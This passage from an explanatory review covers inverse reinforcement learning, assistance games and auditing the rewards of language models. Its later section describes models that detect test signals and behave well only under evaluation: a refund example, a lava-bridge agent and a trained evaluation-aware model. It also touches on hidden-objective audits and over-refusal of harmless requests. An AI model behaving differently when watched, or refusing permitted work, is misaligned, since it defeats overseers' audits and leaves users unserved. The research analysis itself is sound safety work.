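A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have put her block on top to avoid confusion, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. If 20 percent of people want A, each pair builds the right shape this often:

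| | Person is teaching | Person isn't teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's theorem. The pragmatic robot does worse with people who aren't teaching because half of those who want B put their block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even a pragmatic robot with an inaccurate model responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. This control helps a person who can see what went wrong and try again, since she can learn to signal B with a block on top. With the literal robot she has nothing to learn, because it builds B whatever she does. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof takes the limit in which the person is perfectly rational, and they tested the method only in simulation.

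### Playing the game with real people

The best joint strategy described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, though they acknowledge that programming both players is infeasible. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that people could find it easier to give near-optimal demonstrations than to teach optimally, because teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) allows for a suboptimal human partner and looks for the best policy for the robot to commit to.

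*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. However, the person must also follow an algorithm, and the assistant must see the reward after every round, which an observer in IRL never sees.

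Laidlaw and colleagues replace the ideal teacher with a model that imitates people. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without knowing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. It predicts the builder's actions and searches for the most useful response. With the assistant, a simulated builder completed 79.8 percent of the house on average, compared with 70.8 percent alone, and placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200. Real people also took significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

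This is good evidence that an assistant can help people who don't teach optimally. But the model of their actions, like Schwarzer and colleagues' method, needs examples with known goals. These are easier to get for a house than for a city or a career.

An assistant that treats people as optimal can misjudge what they want even if it predicts their behaviour perfectly. Suppose someone can't solve a puzzle without a hint, and the assistant knows this. If it must still interpret her behaviour as optimal, it will infer from her giving up that she doesn't want to solve the puzzle, and it will withhold the hint if giving it has any downside.

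A deeper objection is that the person may not have a reward function to teach. *The Specification Trap (2025)* argues that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Suppose, for example, a courier has circular preferences. When she sees two jobs at a time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but when she sees all three, she picks A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The robot considers two possibilities: B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, or the other way round. In both cases A is worth nothing.

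Showing her all three jobs carries a penalty of 1, so the robot shows her only B and C. She picks B, and the robot becomes confident that B is worth more. If it had shown her all three, she would have picked C more often than B. The robot has no reason to accept the penalty unless it already suspects that her preferences depend on which jobs it shows her.

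## Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers apply IRL to language models in two ways. Some treat written answers as demonstrations, infer a reward from them, and use that reward for training. Others treat a trained model as the demonstrator and try to recover the reward that its developers used. Because that reward is a program the researchers can run, they can check the inferred reward against it, which isn't possible when the demonstrator is a person.

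### Written answers as demonstrations

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward comes only at the end, for the complete answer. The transitions are known and deterministic, so a learner can practise as much as needed, and the reward is the only part of the MDP that is missing.

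The usual way to learn from written answers is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the demonstrators' tokens more probable. This is behaviour cloning. If d(y | x) is the probability that the demonstrators give answer y to prompt x, the KL divergence from their answers to the model's is

E[ log d(y | x) ] − E[ Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], averaged over the demonstrators' answers

The model affects only the second term, so minimising the divergence means maximising the probability of the recorded tokens. This divergence heavily penalises assigning low probability to anything the demonstrators wrote, so a model too small to copy the demonstrators exactly tends to spread its probability widely, including over poor answers.

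Swapping the two distributions gives a divergence that penalises the model for writing things the demonstrators wouldn't. Computing it requires d(y | x), which nobody knows, but a classifier trained to tell the demonstrators' answers from the model's can estimate what is needed. The log-odds of the best possible classifier are

r(x, y) = log [ d(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

and Sun and van der Schaar use these log-odds as the reward.

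The classifier may learn the wrong differences. If a courier firm's staff begin every reply with "Hi there", a classifier can identify their replies without learning anything about good service. Sun and van der Schaar therefore train it on answers from the same model before and after fine-tuning, using the later answers as good examples and the earlier ones as bad examples.

They tested this on harmlessness and helpfulness, with demonstrations written by the language model GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they used the inferred reward to choose one. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chosen answers beat the model's ordinary answers 67.7 percent of the time on harmlessness and lost 17.6 percent. On helpfulness they won 93.2 percent and lost 2.9 percent. Answers chosen with a reward learned from human comparisons won only 48.6 percent of the time on harmlessness,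 but did slightly better than the inferred reward's choices on helpfulness. The inferred reward's gains over fine-tuning are large, but writing several answers takes more computation than writing one, and GPT-4 was judging how well the reward had captured its own style of answer.

### Where the writers' competence enters

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, adapt the maximum-likelihood method that Zeng, Garcia and colleagues developed in 2022. They look for the reward r whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable, where that policy is

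π_r(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

and π_ref is the fine-tuned model they start from. In practice, they treat each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with the model's own answer to the same prompt. They update the reward to fit these comparisons, train the model on the new reward, and repeat.

On a dialogue dataset, two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of standard tests from 60.0 to 62.8 percent, and its score for conversation from 5.4 to 6.6 out of 10. The inferred reward's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers also rose, from 55.9 to 69.8 percent, but its accuracy on questions about safety fell from 62.2 to 48.9 percent, which is no better than guessing. Demonstrations of helpful conversation may provide little information about what a model should refuse to do.

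In a second test, on summarising text, a small model had a win rate of 24 percent against the demonstrator after fine-tuning, and the method raised this to 33 percent. The demonstrator was a larger model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The method needed no human comparisons, but only because those comparisons had already shaped the demonstrations.

Zeng and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are "expert-level". This matters because their training procedure counts every demonstration as better than the model's answer. If the model knows more about customs rules than the courier firm's staff do, its correct answers are ranked below the staff's mistakes, and training pushes it towards those mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar's version assumes only that fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved the model. This assumption is weaker than near-optimality but, as with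 D-REX, the reward will favour any bad habit that fine-tuning made more common.

Inferring a reward has the same ultimate target as supervised fine-tuning, which is to match the demonstrators' distribution of answers. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward, the best policy for Zeng and colleagues' reward matches that distribution exactly, much as Ho and Ermon proved for maximum causal entropy IRL. The improvements over fine-tuning probably come from making better use of limited data and small models, and from training on the model's own answers, rather than from discovering what the demonstrators were trying to achieve.

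Restricting the reward can at least make it easier to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the inferred reward to a few named features of an answer that the developer chooses. Training on this reward improved both the original model and one that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. As with Abbeel and Ng's driving features, the reward can't depend on anything the list leaves out.

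### Recovering a known training reward

Developers often tune a language model to score well on a reward R, with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If 1/β is the weight of the penalty and training finds the best policy, that policy is π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(βR(x, y)). Rearranging gives

R(x, y) = (1/β) log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. For example, suppose tuning raises the probability of a polite reply from 2 to 8 percent and lowers that of a rude one from 4 to 2 percent. The log-ratios are 1.39 and −0.69, so β times the difference in reward is 2.08.

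For language models, the behavioural model comes from the training objective, so it is much easier to defend than the same model of a person. It still requires training to have come close to the optimum, and an auditor needs the language model's answers from both before and after tuning.

In an early test, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then inferred a reward that separated the tuned models' answers from toxic ones. The inferred rewards classified toxic text correctly 84 and 89 percent of the time, slightly better than the training reward. That accuracy is good for a toxicity detector, but it is strange for a reconstruction of the training reward, because an exact copy would have made the same mistakes.

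The training run for the smaller model produced 60 candidate rewards. Eight of them classified text about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic text or rewarded harmless text. One known reward had trained the model, so this variety shows how much about that reward the model's answers left undetermined. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see the variety as a strength, because the candidates could reflect different human preferences.

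### Learning from the hard cases

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce this ambiguity by focusing on "failures", pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. Their reward has two parts. One is trained on every pair, and the other is trained only on the failures, where it must separate the two answers by a wider margin or with greater confidence.

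They tuned four models of 135 million to 410 million parameters, using a public toxicity classifier as the training reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before tuning and one from after, and treated the later answer as preferred. They compared each inferred reward with the classifier using a version of the STARC distance, which subtracts the average from each set of scores, divides by the sum of the absolute values, and adds up the remaining differences. A distance of 0 means the rewards agree perfectly, and 2 means they are exact opposites.

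The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 measures how well the reward classifies answers, with 1 being perfect.

| Method | How it finds failures | F1 | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Not used | 0.747 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum entropy | Not used | 0.760 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Maximum margin | True toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
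| Maximum entropy | True toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Maximum margin | Its own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum entropy | Its own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

In Patel and colleagues' figures, the distance from the training reward rose when the method had no labels, by 24 percent in the maximum margin case. They write instead that the version without labels came closest to the training reward and reduced the error by up to 24 percent. The distance fell only when the method had the true labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have. It also varied more between runs in all four versions, although they report less variation. Forcing wide gaps between similar answers may help the method sort text into toxic and harmless but distort its estimate of how much better one answer is than another.

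The inferred reward was still useful for training. A model tuned on it wrote toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for standard IRL and 4 percent for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of feasible rewards, and conclude that their method makes the reward more identifiable. But they don't prove that the true reward stays in the set. Requiring the courier's near job to be better by at least 1 would also shrink her feasible set, but it would exclude the true rewards if the jobs were worth 10 and 11, because the near job would then be better by only 0.1. A wide margin is most likely to be wrong when two options are close in value. Kim and colleagues' feasible-set method does guarantee that the true reward stays in the set, provided its bounds are correct.

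### Distributions of rewards and later tests

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They update it in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers. The distribution narrowed with each round for both toxicity and helpfulness. For helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the tuned model's answer in about 73 percent of pairs.

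A narrower distribution means that fewer rewards of the assumed form, here a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, fit the data. It doesn't show that the true reward has that form. As with the coin-tossing courier, more data can make an observer more certain of a wrong answer.

Bou and colleagues therefore trained new models on the inferred rewards. The model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. Training on an inferred reward tests it harder than using it to predict which answer came from the tuned model, because training pushes the new model toward answers that the reward scores too highly.

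Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tuned the model Llama-2-7B on five different training rewards. They gave a network one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and trained it to pick out the tuned model's answer. By the formula for R, the probability that answer i is the tuned one is

exp(βR(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(βR(x, yⱼ)), summed over the five answers

because c(x) cancels. The network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the training rewards. When they trained the original model on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the tuned model 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

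This is the strongest evidence here that IRL can recover a useful approximation to a training reward. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour. It is less clear how well such a reward applies to very different prompts. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) calls it an open question when a model's behaviour identifies its reward, and how far this identification fails when the inputs change.

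### Models that behave differently under test

All these audits assume that a model behaves in the same way whether or not someone is auditing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that can pick up a signal z, such as the wording of a prompt, that is more common in tests than in ordinary use. The theorem has three premises:

1. The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
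2. The model's policy can depend on z.
3. Two different objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation and different behaviour elsewhere.

No behavioural test of this kind can then distinguish the two objectives. In the proof, the probability of each possible conversation is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses. These probabilities are the same under both objectives, so the test data have the same distribution, and no analysis of them can identify the objective better than chance.

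The third premise contains most of the conclusion. Two objectives that differ only in untested situations would be indistinguishable even if the model could not detect tests. If it can detect them, there is more reason to expect such differences, and more tests of the same kind may not help. For example, a courier firm might test a support model on complaints whose tracking numbers all begin with TEST. If the model issues proper refunds only when it sees that word, a thousand more of these complaints would not expose the problem.

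Santos-Grueiro says that identifiability results in IRL typically assume stationarity, optimality and a policy that doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. A model that responds to signs of testing violates the last assumption. It may still be optimal, since issuing refunds only under test could be the best policy for some reward. Including the signal in the state would restore a single fixed policy, but the observer would then have no data from states without the signal, which is the same problem as with the courier who never travels the far road.

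The result weakens if the premises do. If nothing distinguishes a test from ordinary use, a model can't behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for cases in between. If I is the information that the signal carries about whether a test is under way, measured with natural logarithms, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

√(2I)

If I is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. An evaluator who can test on a random sample of real conversations can therefore estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, even without identifying its objective. Rare but serious failures can still fall well within a 10-point limit.

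In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two agents crossing a bridge over lava. One always took the safe route, while the other took a shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In testing, every bridge had guardrails, and over 100,000 runs the agents failed almost equally often, 0.009 and 0.008 percent of the time. When half the bridges had none, the first agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second failed 48 percent of the time.

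Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model to output "refuse" when a message said it was under evaluation and "comply" when the message said it was in use. The model did this perfectly on new prompts with the original messages, but gave the intended output only 15.9 percent of the time when the messages were reworded. This shows that developers can easily train such a policy on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces one. An evaluator would also have exposed this policy at once by removing the message.

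### A summary of behaviour or a goal inside the model

Patel and colleagues describe their method as recovering the reward signals that a model has "internalized". But the log-ratio formula produces a reward for any pair of models, regardless of how they were trained. Santos-Grueiro's model learned from labelled examples, without any reward, and the formula would still produce one for it. That reward would summarise how the model's behaviour had changed and could predict its answers well, but it would not be evidence that the model represents a goal.

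A goal in the stronger sense would be something inside the model that represents possible outcomes and steers its answers towards some of them. This could differ from the training reward too. Suppose developers train a model with a toxicity classifier, and the model learns only to avoid 200 offensive words. On prompts like those used in training, the classifier and the word list may both fit the model's answers. An auditor who correctly inferred the word list would then score badly in these experiments, because the researchers treat the training reward, here the classifier, as the correct answer.

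Beigi and colleagues go further than most by breaking their inferred reward into features that people can label, such as padding and unnecessary caveats. Penalising the harmful features cut a model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent. This is a practical success, but identifying the features required examples of the bad behaviour. The features also come from the network that represents the inferred reward, so they don't show how the audited model produces its answers.

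Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at a model's internal activations. This could distinguish two objectives that lead to the same test behaviour if the underlying computations differ, though current tools may not be good enough for firm guarantees. *LocusRL* (2026) contrasts an IRL-based audit with a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, in which investigators looked for a hidden objective using a model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. An investigator who finds a promising internal feature still has to work out what it represents, as with the variables in Alice's poker program.
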